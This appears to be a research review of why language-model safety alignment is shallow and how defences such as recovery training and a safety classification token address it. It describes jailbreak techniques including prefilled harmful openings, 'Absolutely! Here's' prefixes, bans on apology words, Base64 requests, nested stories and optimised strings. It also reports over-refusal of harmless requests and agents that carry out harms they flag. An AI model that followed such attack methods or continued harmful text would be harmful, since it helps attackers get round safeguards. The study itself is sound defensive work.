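*Any-Depth Alignment* tests whether models still have safety knowledge after they have begun to give harmful help. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then had other models continue from partway through those answers. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9B refused only 0.4 percent of AdvBench requests. When the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn at that point, it refused 90.8 percent. They did not change the model's parameters or tell it that anything was wrong.

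A probe trained on hidden states at the inserted marker did even better, detecting nearly all the harmful responses at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. The signal was much harder to read at the last token of the response. The probe's accuracy may be partly due to style, because its harmful training examples came from the same altered GPT model as the test responses, while its harmless ones came from elsewhere. But the probe also cut the success rate of ordinary jailbreaks against Gemma, where Gemma wrote the harmful text itself, from over 50 percent to 2 percent. It flagged only 0.4 percent of the harmless *XSTest* prompts.

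*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that simple classifiers given only the request separated normal from malicious requests well, but had low accuracy on harmless requests of the kind that models wrongly refuse. The classifiers may have relied on the same misleading cues as the models.

The signal also remained after training that removed refusals. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the probe still detected more than 99 percent of harmful responses 100 tokens into the response. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it detected about 90 percent in Gemma. In a less aligned model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe worked almost perfectly, but inserting the marker triggered refusals less reliably. Refusal training may therefore do more to make models act on the signal than to create it.

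These results make it hard to maintain that models never learned to recognise harmful text, but they may still not have learned to judge disguised requests. The hidden states of harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt, much as in the plot by Wang and colleagues, and separated only as the response went on. A guide to burglary is easier to recognise than a disguised request for one. Models may therefore have poorly learned the part of Li and Kim's safety task that comes before the first word of the response, even if they learned the later part well.

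### The late drop in reasoning models

Researchers can also look for a judgement of harm in a reasoning model's chain of thought. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish refusals of AdvBench requests from ordinary answers, using the hidden state at the final token. They then applied the probe to each token of the reasoning to get a "refusal score", the estimated probability that the model would refuse.

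In poorly aligned models, including two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the score for harmful requests rose and then levelled off at about the same height as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning, a drop Yin and colleagues call the "refusal cliff". The marker alone does not explain the drop, since better-aligned models showed little or none there.

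Yin and colleagues traced the drop in the score to a small number of attention heads. Switching off 3 percent of the heads reduced attack success to below 10 percent. Without intervention, it was about 32 percent for the two distilled models on JailbreakBench, a set of direct harmful requests. This shows that the heads affect refusals, but heads can have several functions, and they warn that removing these heads may damage other abilities.

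They also fine-tuned the two models on 700 examples, chosen from about 40,000 because they had the largest drops. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell to 5 and 3 percent, compared with 2.5 and 1 percent after training on the full set. Training on so few examples seems more likely to have led the models to use their existing knowledge of harm when answering than to have taught them what harm is. It is less clear whether choosing examples by their drop matters. The rival selection methods all used thousands of examples, so a random 700 might have done as well.

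Calling the score an "intention to refuse" may be too strong, because the probe's training data, like the data used to find the refusal direction, did not separate harm from refusal. If the probe learned to detect harm, the high scores mean that the model represents the harm while reasoning about it, and the drop means that the hidden state has begun to reflect the coming answer. This would match the two signals that Zhao and colleagues found.

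Under either interpretation, these models recognise the harm before they fail, which counts against the claim that they never learned to recognise it. They have not learned to use that recognition when they answer. The reasoning itself may interfere, since the drop shrank and refusals became more common when Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short. But a late drop cannot explain every failure. Phi-4-reasoning had almost no drop, yet nearly half the attacks in the test by Hu and colleagues succeeded against it.

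### Judgements that models state but do not act on

The gap between knowledge and behaviour also appears outside refusals. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B ranked a hazardous medical case above a harmless one 98.2 percent of the time, while the model's written answers identified only 45.1 percent of the hazards. The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other is misleading, but the model clearly did not fully use information that a simple classifier could read.

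Asking a model for its judgement avoids the need for a probe. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) counted how often open-weight models identified a harm as wrong but gave guidance on it anyway. The rate was 4 percent for human trafficking and 79 percent for surveillance. If models had never learned to connect judgement with refusal, we would expect a smaller difference between topics. Perhaps refusal examples cover trafficking better. Also, some surveillance is legal, so a model can judge it wrong without having a clear reason to refuse.

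*SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer, comparing harmful tasks with nearly identical harmless ones. The agents could report the relevant fact correctly in 84 to 95 percent of tasks. When shown the same pages and asked for a judgement, they flagged most of the harms they went on to commit. However, much of this apparent knowledge was a general readiness to say "stop", since agents that did not reason first said it in 62 to 73 percent of the harmful tasks and in 38 to 44 percent of the harmless ones.

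Those agents read the facts but did not put them together to judge the task harmful. They said to stop in 29 to 45 percent of harmful tasks when the decisive fact was on the current screen, but in only 2 to 14 percent when they had read it several screens earlier. Agents that reasoned did make the judgement, but confirmed the harmful action anyway. Written reasoning can therefore help agents make the judgement, but getting them to act on it calls for training that ties the action to the judgement, as the final review does in the guidelines of Wang and colleagues.

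## Why the safety signal might be weak

If models can often recognise harm without acting on it, training must leave the link between recognition and refusal weak. Li and Kim argue that this happens because the same training also teaches tone, style and phrasing, which dilutes the safety signal. If they are right, developers should strengthen the safety signal or separate it from the other goals. Qi and colleagues argue instead that the link is weak because training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. In that case, developers should extend the safety signal to later tokens.

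### What the entropy test measured

Li and Kim looked for signs of dilution in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three kinds of prompt. Direct prompts state a harmful request plainly. Prefilled prompts also force the response to open with words such as "Sure, here is". Nested prompts hide the request inside a story within a story. At each of the first 100 tokens of the response, Li and Kim took the model's scores for the 100 most likely next tokens and measured how uncertain the model was. One measure was entropy:

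$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely. The other measure, sharpness, shows how much of the probability falls on the top few tokens. In both models, entropy rose and sharpness fell from direct to prefilled to nested prompts. Li and Kim took this as a sign that the models were confused and as evidence that an implicit safety signal is unreliable under attack.

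The test shows that the models' next token was less predictable, but not that their choice between refusing and helping was. Suppose one model is equally likely to refuse or help, and gives "I" and "Sure" a probability of 0.5 each. Its entropy is about 0.69. A second model always helps but has ten equally likely ways to begin, so its entropy is about 2.3. The first model has lower entropy, even though its choice between refusing and helping is less predictable. A better measure would compare the total probability of openings that refuse with that of openings that help.

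The three kinds of prompt also lead to different kinds of text. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses to direct harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Stock refusals are easy to predict, while a story can continue in many ways, so entropy should rise on nested prompts even if the model is not uncertain about whether to refuse. Testing harmless nested stories would have helped control for this difference.

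Even if the models do hesitate, that would not show that style objectives caused the hesitation. Nested prompts are probably rare in refusal training, and a model may hesitate because they are unfamiliar. Both models had also learned style and safety together, so Li and Kim had no model without the style training to compare them with.

### The missing experiment

To test dilution, researchers would have to vary the competing objectives and hold the safety data fixed. They could train several copies of one pretrained model on the same refusals, the same number of times, and vary only the number of examples about tone and format. Other copies would receive arithmetic problems instead of those examples, because extra training of any kind may erode refusals. If Li and Kim are right, attack success should rise with the number of tone and format examples, and faster than it does with the number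 of arithmetic problems.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, came closest to this. They fine-tuned models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, and added between 4,000 and 20,000 general instructions. The more general data they added, the less safety improved. The table gives results, in percent, from a related comparison of training on the safety data alone and training on the same data plus 12,000 general examples. Attack success is measured on WildJailbreak, a jailbreak test, and MMLU is an exam in academic subjects.

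| Model | Training | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 40.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety only | 0.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety and general | 16.3 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 18.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety only | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety and general | 15.3 | 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Safety only | 0.0 | 6.3 |
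| Mistral-7B | Safety and general | 29.4 | 55.5 |

The near-zero rates make the evidence for dilution look stronger than it is. After training on safety data alone, Llama and Mistral could barely answer exam questions, and Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless requests. Much of what the general data diluted was therefore indiscriminate refusal. The Qwen result is more informative because that model kept most of its MMLU score. But on two other jailbreak tests, mixing in general data raised the attack success rate against Qwen only from about 0.1 to about 2 percent. The added data also consisted of ordinary instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about style.

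Researchers who run the missing experiment will need to measure over-refusal at several mixing ratios. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) varied the share of general data in the safety training of a small Portuguese model from 10 to 60 percent. Over-refusal did not consistently rise or fall as that share increased, and the curve bent at 40 to 50 percent. Comparing only two mixes could easily have missed this.

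Adding more safety data does not always make models safer, as it should if dilution were the main problem. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. When the examples came from the BeaverTails dataset, the models became less safe as the share of safety data grew. When they came from the Aegis dataset, a few examples sharply reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suspect that the BeaverTails examples were noisy and that the Aegis examples covered too few kinds of risk, so the models overfitted to those. These results fit the underspecification argument better than dilution.

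### How small the safety share could be

An invented but plausible example shows how the safety signal might be diluted. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples, of which 150 pair a harmful request with a refusal. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) used a similar share, 15 percent, as a realistic scenario for production models. Suppose also that every response is 200 tokens long and that the first three tokens of a refusal determine whether the model refuses.

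The 150 refusals contain 450 of these deciding tokens, out of 200,000 tokens in all. Early in training, let the model give each deciding token a probability of 0.05, for a loss of about 3.0, and every other token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. The deciding tokens then carry this share of the loss:

$$\frac{450\times 3.0}{450\times 3.0+199{,}550\times 0.69}\approx 0.01$$

The tokens that decide whether the model refuses account for only about 1 percent of the loss. If the developer trained on the refusals alone, their share would still be only about 6 percent, because most of a refusal is apology and explanation. The openings of helpful answers also matter, since they teach the model when not to refuse. If we count them as deciding tokens with the same initial probability, the share is 6 percent whatever the mix of refusals and general data. The general data then doesn't dilute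 the training signal for the choice, although it pushes the model towards helping.

A small share slows learning but need not leave the lesson half learned. Suppose that safety depends on a single parameter $\theta$ and is best served by $\theta=1$, while the other goals are best served by $\theta=0$. If safety has a weight of $w$, training minimises:

$$w(\theta-1)^2+(1-w)\theta^2$$

The minimum is at $\theta=w$, so with a weight of 0.15, the parameter settles at 0.15 however long training lasts. But if the other goals depend on a different parameter, $\theta$ can reach 1 for any weight above zero. Lasting dilution therefore requires a conflict between the goals, and a pleasant tone does not obviously conflict with refusing, since a refusal can be polite.

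Mou and colleagues provide some evidence that the conflict is avoidable. When they trained only a small add-on to Qwen (a method called LoRA) on the safety data alone, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 40.1 to 7.8 percent, with almost no loss of general ability. They found that the add-on acted mostly along directions that the original model used little. Ordinary training of all the parameters may not separate the goals as well. Still, helpfulness seems more likely than style to conflict with safety, because safety training is meant to prevent helpful answers to harmful requests.

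### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. The first, competing objectives, is a conflict between safety and what the model learned from pretraining and from training to follow instructions. An attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose between them.

In one example, Wei and colleagues ask a model what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, and tell it to begin its answer with "Absolutely! Here's". According to them, this works in two steps. The model first follows the instruction about the opening, because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. It then carries on with the answer, because a refusal would be very unlikely to follow those words in pretraining text. When they changed the required opening to "Hello!",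 GPT-4 no longer gave harmful answers.

In another attack, the prompt forbids apologies and words such as "cannot" and "unable", which removes the usual ways to start a refusal. When the rules were reversed to invite the model to consider apologising, it produced no harmful answers. An attacker can also ask for an answer without long words, which makes a professionally worded refusal unlikely. Style competes with safety in these attacks, but only because the attacker asks for a particular style.

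In Wei and colleagues' account, the goals conflict when the model responds, so even a strong safety signal could be overridden. In Li and Kim's account, competition during training has already weakened the signal before any attack. The entropy test cannot distinguish these cases, because a model could be equally uncertain whether the safety signal and the one competing with it are both strong or both weak.

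The second failure, mismatched generalization, happens when a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 refused a plain request but answered the same request in Base64, a code that represents text as strings of letters, digits and symbols. It had evidently learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training probably contained nothing like it. Training on more varied refusals might fix this, but removing every style objective would not, because the model still would not have learned to refuse requests in that form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the idea further by combining attacks that a model could resist one at a time.

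Attacks built on the two failures succeeded on more than 96 percent of the prompts tested, including all 32 taken from the developers' own safety tests. The models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, are long out of date, but the argument about scale depends less on which models were tested. Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what training rewards. They also warned that scaling could worsen mismatched generalization by giving models abilities that safety training doesn't cover.

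Their successes show that the two ideas are useful for designing attacks, but are weaker evidence about causes, since forcing the first words of a response should also work if safety depends mostly on those words.

### Safety in the opening words

Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening of a response alone affects whether the response is harmful. They made pretrained models, which had no safety alignment, begin their responses to 330 harmful instructions with the first words of a typical refusal. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful.

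| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The unaligned models looked almost as safe as the aligned ones when their responses began with a long enough refusal. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to provide what they just refused, and models learn this pattern in pretraining. So safety training can make a model look safe just by making it more likely to open with a refusal.

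The arithmetic of a response shows why this is a shortcut. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to a request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$. Its probability is:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

If training reduces the first factor to 0, the harmful answer becomes impossible, even if the second factor is still 1. But if an attacker supplies $h_1$, only the second factor matters, and the model completes the answer.

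Aligned models appear to take this shortcut, since their KL divergence from the pretrained models is concentrated in the opening tokens of harmful answers. They can also be led to give harmful answers if someone writes the opening for them. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful help 42.1 percent of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57 percent.

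Qi and colleagues suggest that training has little effect on later tokens because it never covers the situations in which they matter. People who write refusals for supervised fine-tuning don't begin with harmful content, such as half a bomb recipe, and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and once it reliably starts with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that the reward model could penalise.

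### Two repairs for shallow alignment

The first repair added the missing situations to the training data. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions and wrote responses that begin with part of a harmful answer, then abruptly switch to a refusal. The harmful part was empty half the time and between 1 and 100 tokens long otherwise. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples together with harmless instructions. The table shows attack success in percent. HEx-PHI is their set of 330 harmful instructions, and MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful requests.

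| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised string, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised string, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Changed sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8 to 49.5. The KL divergence on later tokens rose, as intended, but Qi and colleagues point out that this alone would prove little, because the change could be towards safety or away from it. The attack results are better evidence of safety. Attack success fell below 5 percent for supplied openings, which closely resemble the new training examples, and to 1 percent for changed sampling settings on MaliciousInstruct. It was still 18 to 19 percent for optimised strings.

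The second repair protects the opening when someone fine-tunes an aligned model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers raised attack success from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in just six updates, and changed the first few tokens most. Qi and colleagues therefore limited how far training could change each token. Their method multiplies the usual update for the token at position $t$ by this weight:

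$$w_t=2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

At the start, the two models are the same and the weight is 1. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model. With $\beta_t=2$, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight falls to about 0.02, and training almost stops pushing in that direction. With $\beta_t=0.1$, used after the fifth token, the weight is still about 0.89. (For the first token they used 0.5.)

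This constraint reduced attack success after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful answers from 88.9 to 4.6 percent for Llama and from 81.6 to 1.9 percent for Gemma. Models could still learn most ordinary tasks. Llama's score for summarising conversations rose from 25.5 to 50.1, compared with 51.7 under normal fine-tuning, though the constraint lowered its mathematics score by 4.3 points. The results show that refusals depend heavily on their opening words, but not how well the model judges requests, because the constraint would also protect a model that refused any request containing the word "kill".

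### Why gradients concentrate early

Training adjusts parameters along the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If later tokens contribute little to the gradient, training will change them little. For a single token, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Before the model computes $p$, it gives every possible token a score, $z$. The effect of the correct token's own score on the loss is:

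$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=p-1$$

The push a token produces shrinks as its probability rises, from 0.99 at a probability of 0.01 to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. A pretrained model gives "I cannot" a low probability after a harmful request, so those tokens produce strong pushes. Once they are in place, the rest of the refusal is already likely, so the model has less to learn from it.

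Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turned this idea into a theorem. They define autoregressive consistency as a model's tendency to continue a response in the way it has begun. In their idealised version, after some position $t_c$ the pretrained model gives every correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. The proof then proceeds as follows:

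1. If one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the scores barely change the probabilities. The matrix $A_t$ that describes this sensitivity has a squared size below $2\epsilon$.
2. Parameters affect the probabilities only through the scores. If $C$ is the greatest effect that the parameters can have on the scores, their effect on the probabilities is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
3. The gradients of both supervised fine-tuning and DPO are sums of terms that contain this effect, one for each token. The terms after $t_c$ are therefore small, and the early tokens dominate the first update.
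4. Because the first update barely changes the later tokens, the pretrained model's confidence in them survives with a slightly larger $\epsilon$. The same reasoning applies to the second update, and so on.

If the learning rate is small enough, the aligned model ends up close to the pretrained one at every position after $t_c$. The more updates there are, the smaller the rate must be, which limits how far the parameters can move in total. The theorem therefore does not rule out that longer or more forceful training would change the later tokens too.

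The assumption about confidence is also much stronger than the measurements support. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at only about 0.5. They reasonably call this high for open-ended text and treat it as support for a softer version of the assumption. But with $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound in the second step is $C$, which rules out nothing. By the formula for a single token, a probability of 0.5 produces a push about half as strong as a probability of 0.01. In a refusal with 300 later tokens, their combined push could easily make up for this difference, unless the individual pushes largely cancel.

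In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that the training signal concentrates on early tokens for two other reasons. The first is that later tokens depend on longer stretches of text, which weakens the gradient as it passes back through the network. The second is that early tokens influence everything after them, so the loss on later tokens also helps train the computations at early positions, while only the last token's loss trains the computation at the last position. This second reason needs some care because a language model uses the same parameters at every position, so an update prompted by an early token can also change the model's behavior at later positions.

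Bach and colleagues found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, the aligned model's KL divergence from the pretrained model fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. The tokens to which the pretrained model still gave higher probability than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. They take such tokens as a sign of unfinished safety training. But whenever the two models' distributions differ, some tokens must be more probable under the pretrained model, because each model's probabilities add up to 1.

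Li and Kim's intervention is more persuasive. As the aligned model wrote, they lowered the scores of tokens the pretrained model favoured, in proportion to the difference between the two models. The success rate of an attack that supplied the first four tokens fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by less than 5 points. The intervention exaggerates whatever alignment changed, so alignment must have left some tendency towards safety even in later tokens. This agrees with the signal that *Any-Depth Alignment* found late in harmful responses. Li and Kim could reasonably call this tendency diluted, but weak gradients would also produce it.

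### Where the explanations disagree

Giving ordinary refusals a larger share of the training should make a model more robust if the main problem is dilution. If the main problem is position, it should help little against an attacker who supplies the opening of the response, because the added refusals start at the beginning, like the old ones. In a relevant comparison, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, each time giving safety half the weight in the loss and harmless instructions the other half. The three versions used ordinary refusals, refusals that come after a harmful opening (following Qi and colleagues), and refusals that resume after a harmful passage in the middle.

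They attacked each version by supplying either a harmful opening or part of a refusal followed by a harmful passage. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Training | Opening, 25 | Opening, 100 | Middle, 25 | Middle, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
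| Recovery from a harmful middle | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Safety data had half the weight in training, far more than usual, yet the model trained on ordinary refusals remained highly vulnerable to both attacks. Every version used the same 256 instructions for its safety data, so the gains came from changing where the refusals began. This is the best evidence against dilution as the main cause of these failures. It also suggests that situations missing from the training data matter more than weak gradients. At later tokens, ordinary refusals teach the model only how to continue a refusal, so stronger gradients there would still not teach it to break off a harmful answer.

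The concentration of alignment in a response's opening tokens explains much less about disguised requests. When a persuasive story or a request in Base64 gets past a model, the model starts helping without anyone supplying the opening for it, even though alignment changed those tokens most. Something must have gone wrong in how the model determines whether to refuse. A diluted safety signal could cause this, but so could mismatched generalization or an underspecified rule. Neither the concentration in opening tokens nor a diluted signal explains why a model would refuse to say how to kill a Linux process, since a weak safety signal should produce too few refusals, not refusals of harmless requests.

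Both explanations can be true, since a model could learn a weak safety judgement and also apply it only at the start of its reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) suggests that the place where the judgement acts can move. It trained a model to write an assessment and a decision before its reply. The divergence caused by training then peaked near the decision, not at the first tokens, and faded afterwards. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the change. Alignment may therefore be concentrated where the model decides how to respond, which in an ordinary chat model is the first few words.

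Safety can also be concentrated in parts of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and other work in which 5 percent of neurons accounted for over 90 percent of the effect. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such findings show that some refusal behaviour is modular, not that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

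Li and Kim argue that recovery examples do not solve the underlying problem, because a model trained to recover from one harmful opening may still fail when harm appears in the middle of a response or several times. The table partly supports this, since training on harmful openings protected the model less well against harmful passages in the middle. But Lyu and colleagues largely closed that gap with a different set of recovery examples and no safety label. Li and Kim's remedy, a classification token used to assess the text as the model writes it, therefore has to do better than recovery training, not just ordinary refusals.

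## Adding an explicit safety label during training and generation

If safety has to share its training signal with tone and style, one remedy is to give it a separate signal. Li and Kim do this with label supervision, training a model to classify each request as safe or unsafe while it learns to answer. They then use the label during generation to interrupt harmful responses.

### The classification token

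Li and Kim based the design on BERT, an older language model that researchers use to classify text. They put a special classification token at the start of every input. A small extra layer turns this token's final hidden state into a probability that the text is safe. The model uses that hidden state only to judge safety, not to predict words.

Fine-tuning then minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

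$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual loss on the response, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the negative log-probability of the correct label. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.01, which keeps the label from dominating the training. Suppose the classifier gives a harmful request an even chance of being safe, for a loss of about 0.69, and the response loss, averaged over tokens, is also 0.69. The label then supplies about 9 percent of the total loss if $\lambda=0.1$ and 1 percent if $\lambda=0.01$. One percent is no more than the deciding tokens supplied in the earlier example of dilution. Although the label may get little weight, it has an output that isn't used for tone or style.

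Li and Kim also control attention, the flow of information between tokens. Tokens normally attend only to earlier ones, so a token at the start would have no others to attend to. During fine-tuning, they let the classification token attend to the whole request but not the response. The request's tokens cannot attend to the classification token, but the response's tokens can, which lets the safety signal influence the answer.

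They applied the method to two models. Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model, first received extra pretraining on Wikipedia, with safety labels from the classifier Llama Guard 3. In this stage the classification token could attend to all the text but no other token could attend to it, so ordinary text prediction worked as before. They then fine-tuned the model on 29,600 examples, half of them malicious. The malicious requests all came from the safety dataset ALERT, and the responses to them were refusals with explanations. The harmless requests came from LIMA and from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Mistral-7B-Instruct, already a chat model, received only the fine-tuning.

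### Judging the response as it grows

A request can look safe while the response to it turns harmful, so the system recomputes the label during generation. What the classification token reads depends on the labels so far:

- If the request was unsafe, the token reads the request and the first ten tokens of the response.
- If the request was safe, it reads only the latest ten tokens of the response. This focuses on new content and saves computation.
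- If the label changes from safe to unsafe partway through, it reads from ten tokens before the change to ten tokens after it, so that a single alarming word is less likely to cause a refusal.

The system then applies a fixed rule to the label. If the request is labeled unsafe, the system immediately inserts "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model completes the sentence. If the label turns unsafe later, the system inserts the same words after a set number of consecutive unsafe checks, at most three. Li and Kim preferred this to stopping the response, which would give the user no explanation and might block more harmless requests.

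Suppose a user asks for a story in which a burglar trains an apprentice. The request gets a safe label, and the model starts writing. Forty tokens later, the burglar begins to explain how to force a particular lock, and the label turns unsafe. After three unsafe labels in a row, the refusal opening appears in the middle of the story. The model will probably go on to refuse, because even the pretrained models that Qi and colleagues tested rarely gave harmful help after such an opening.

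Checking at every token takes a lot of compute, so Li and Kim compared four schedules: one check at the start, a check every ten tokens, frequent checks that taper off, and a check at every token. Tapering worked about as well as checking at every token and added less than 0.2 tokens per token generated, or fewer than 40 for a 200-token response.

### Results by type of attack

The table gives attack success rates in percent for four versions of Llama-2-7B. Li and Kim trained the first two without the label, one on the same fine-tuning data alone and the other also with DPO on further preference data. The third is Meta's chat model.

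| Attack | Refusals only | Refusals and DPO | Meta's chat model | With the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, AdvBench | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Direct, HEx-PHI | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Supplied opening, AdvBench | 92.7 | 12.1 | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| Supplied opening, HEx-PHI | 92.7 | 21.5 | 60.9 | 1.2 |
| Optimised string (GCG) | 41.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| Optimised prompt (AutoDAN) | 13.1 | 0.8 | 61.3 | 0.8 |
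| Nested story (DeepInception) | 38.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 2.0 |
| Changed sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 98.0 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| Changed sampling, AdvBench | 89.0 | 0.0 | 87.0 | 0.0 |

Li and Kim highlight a fall from 93 percent to below 1 percent on AdvBench, measured when the attacker supplies the first words of the response. The request is as plain as in the direct test, so it is easy to classify, and the rule then puts a refusal after the attacker's words. This improves robustness, but it doesn't require a better judgement of harm.

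DPO without a label did as well as the labelled model, or slightly better, against AutoDAN, nested stories and changed sampling settings. The label had a clear advantage over DPO only against supplied openings and optimised strings (GCG). Meta's model did worst on AutoDAN because Li and Kim optimised those prompts against it and reused them on the other models. They argue that recomputing the label disrupts the fixed signal that a GCG string relies on. They did not report a harder test, in which the string is optimised to produce both a harmful answer and a safe label.

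In Mistral, attack success fell from 92.1 to 0.4 percent for supplied openings on AdvBench, from 66 to 0 percent for GCG, and from 82 to 10 percent for nested stories. However, Li and Kim had no version of Mistral trained on the same refusals without the label. The refusals alone probably account for much of the fall on direct AdvBench requests, from 42.3 to 0.2 percent, since training on them without the label brought Llama down to 1.2 percent.

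Four further tests used altered requests from ALERT, the source of the malicious training examples. Llama's rate on these tests was already below 0.5 percent with refusals alone, so they could show little about the label's effect.

The most relevant alternative to the label is Qi and colleagues' recovery training. When attacks supplied 5 to 40 harmful tokens, they succeeded 0.9 to 2.7 percent of the time with the label, 0.7 to 2.4 points less than after recovery training. Li and Kim took the recovery-training figures from the earlier paper, which started from Meta's chat model and used a different judge, so gaps this small may not mean much. The gap was larger on HEx-PHI when attacks changed the sampling settings. Their success rate was 0 with the label, about 11 points lower than after recovery training. Li and Kim lacked the computing power to compare the two methods on optimised strings.

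### A better judgement or a built-in filter

A separate program that detected harmful text and inserted a refusal could produce similar results, even if the model learned nothing new about safety. For the results to support the hypothesis that alignment is superficial because the safety task is implicit, training on the label would have to improve the model's own judgement or behaviour.

Li and Kim provide the best evidence by testing the trained Llama without its classification token. Attack success on direct AdvBench requests was 1.15 percent, the same as for the model trained only on refusals. On HEx-PHI it was 3.03 percent, compared with 3.33 percent for the refusals-only model and 0.3 percent with the token present. So the label did little for the model's ordinary refusals. However, these rates left little room for improvement, and the test did not include jailbreaks. It would be more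 informative to supply a harmful opening to the model without its token. If attack success returned to about 93 percent, the protection would have to come from the filter.

The ablations only partly isolate the effect of each component of the method. Removing the extra pretraining raised attack success slightly, so the Wikipedia stage cannot explain most of the advantage over refusals alone. Turning off the inserted refusals clearly weakened the defence, so attention to the classification token is not enough by itself. Removing the attention rules also weakened the defence, but in that test Li and Kim let the classification token read the whole request and response instead of the selected parts. The response could still attend to the token, so no ablation shows how well the inserted refusals would work alone.

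Another experiment did isolate the effect of attention. Li and Kim turned off the inserted refusals and asked a harmless question about learning to cook. At the tenth token of the answer, they inserted a sentence promising instructions for killing a person. They then compared the continuations with no, normal and extra attention to the classification token. Attention to the token changed the response, and extra attention strengthened the effect. The label can therefore influence the response through attention. But the experiment covers only one constructed scenario, and it doesn't show how much of the fall in attack success this influence explains.

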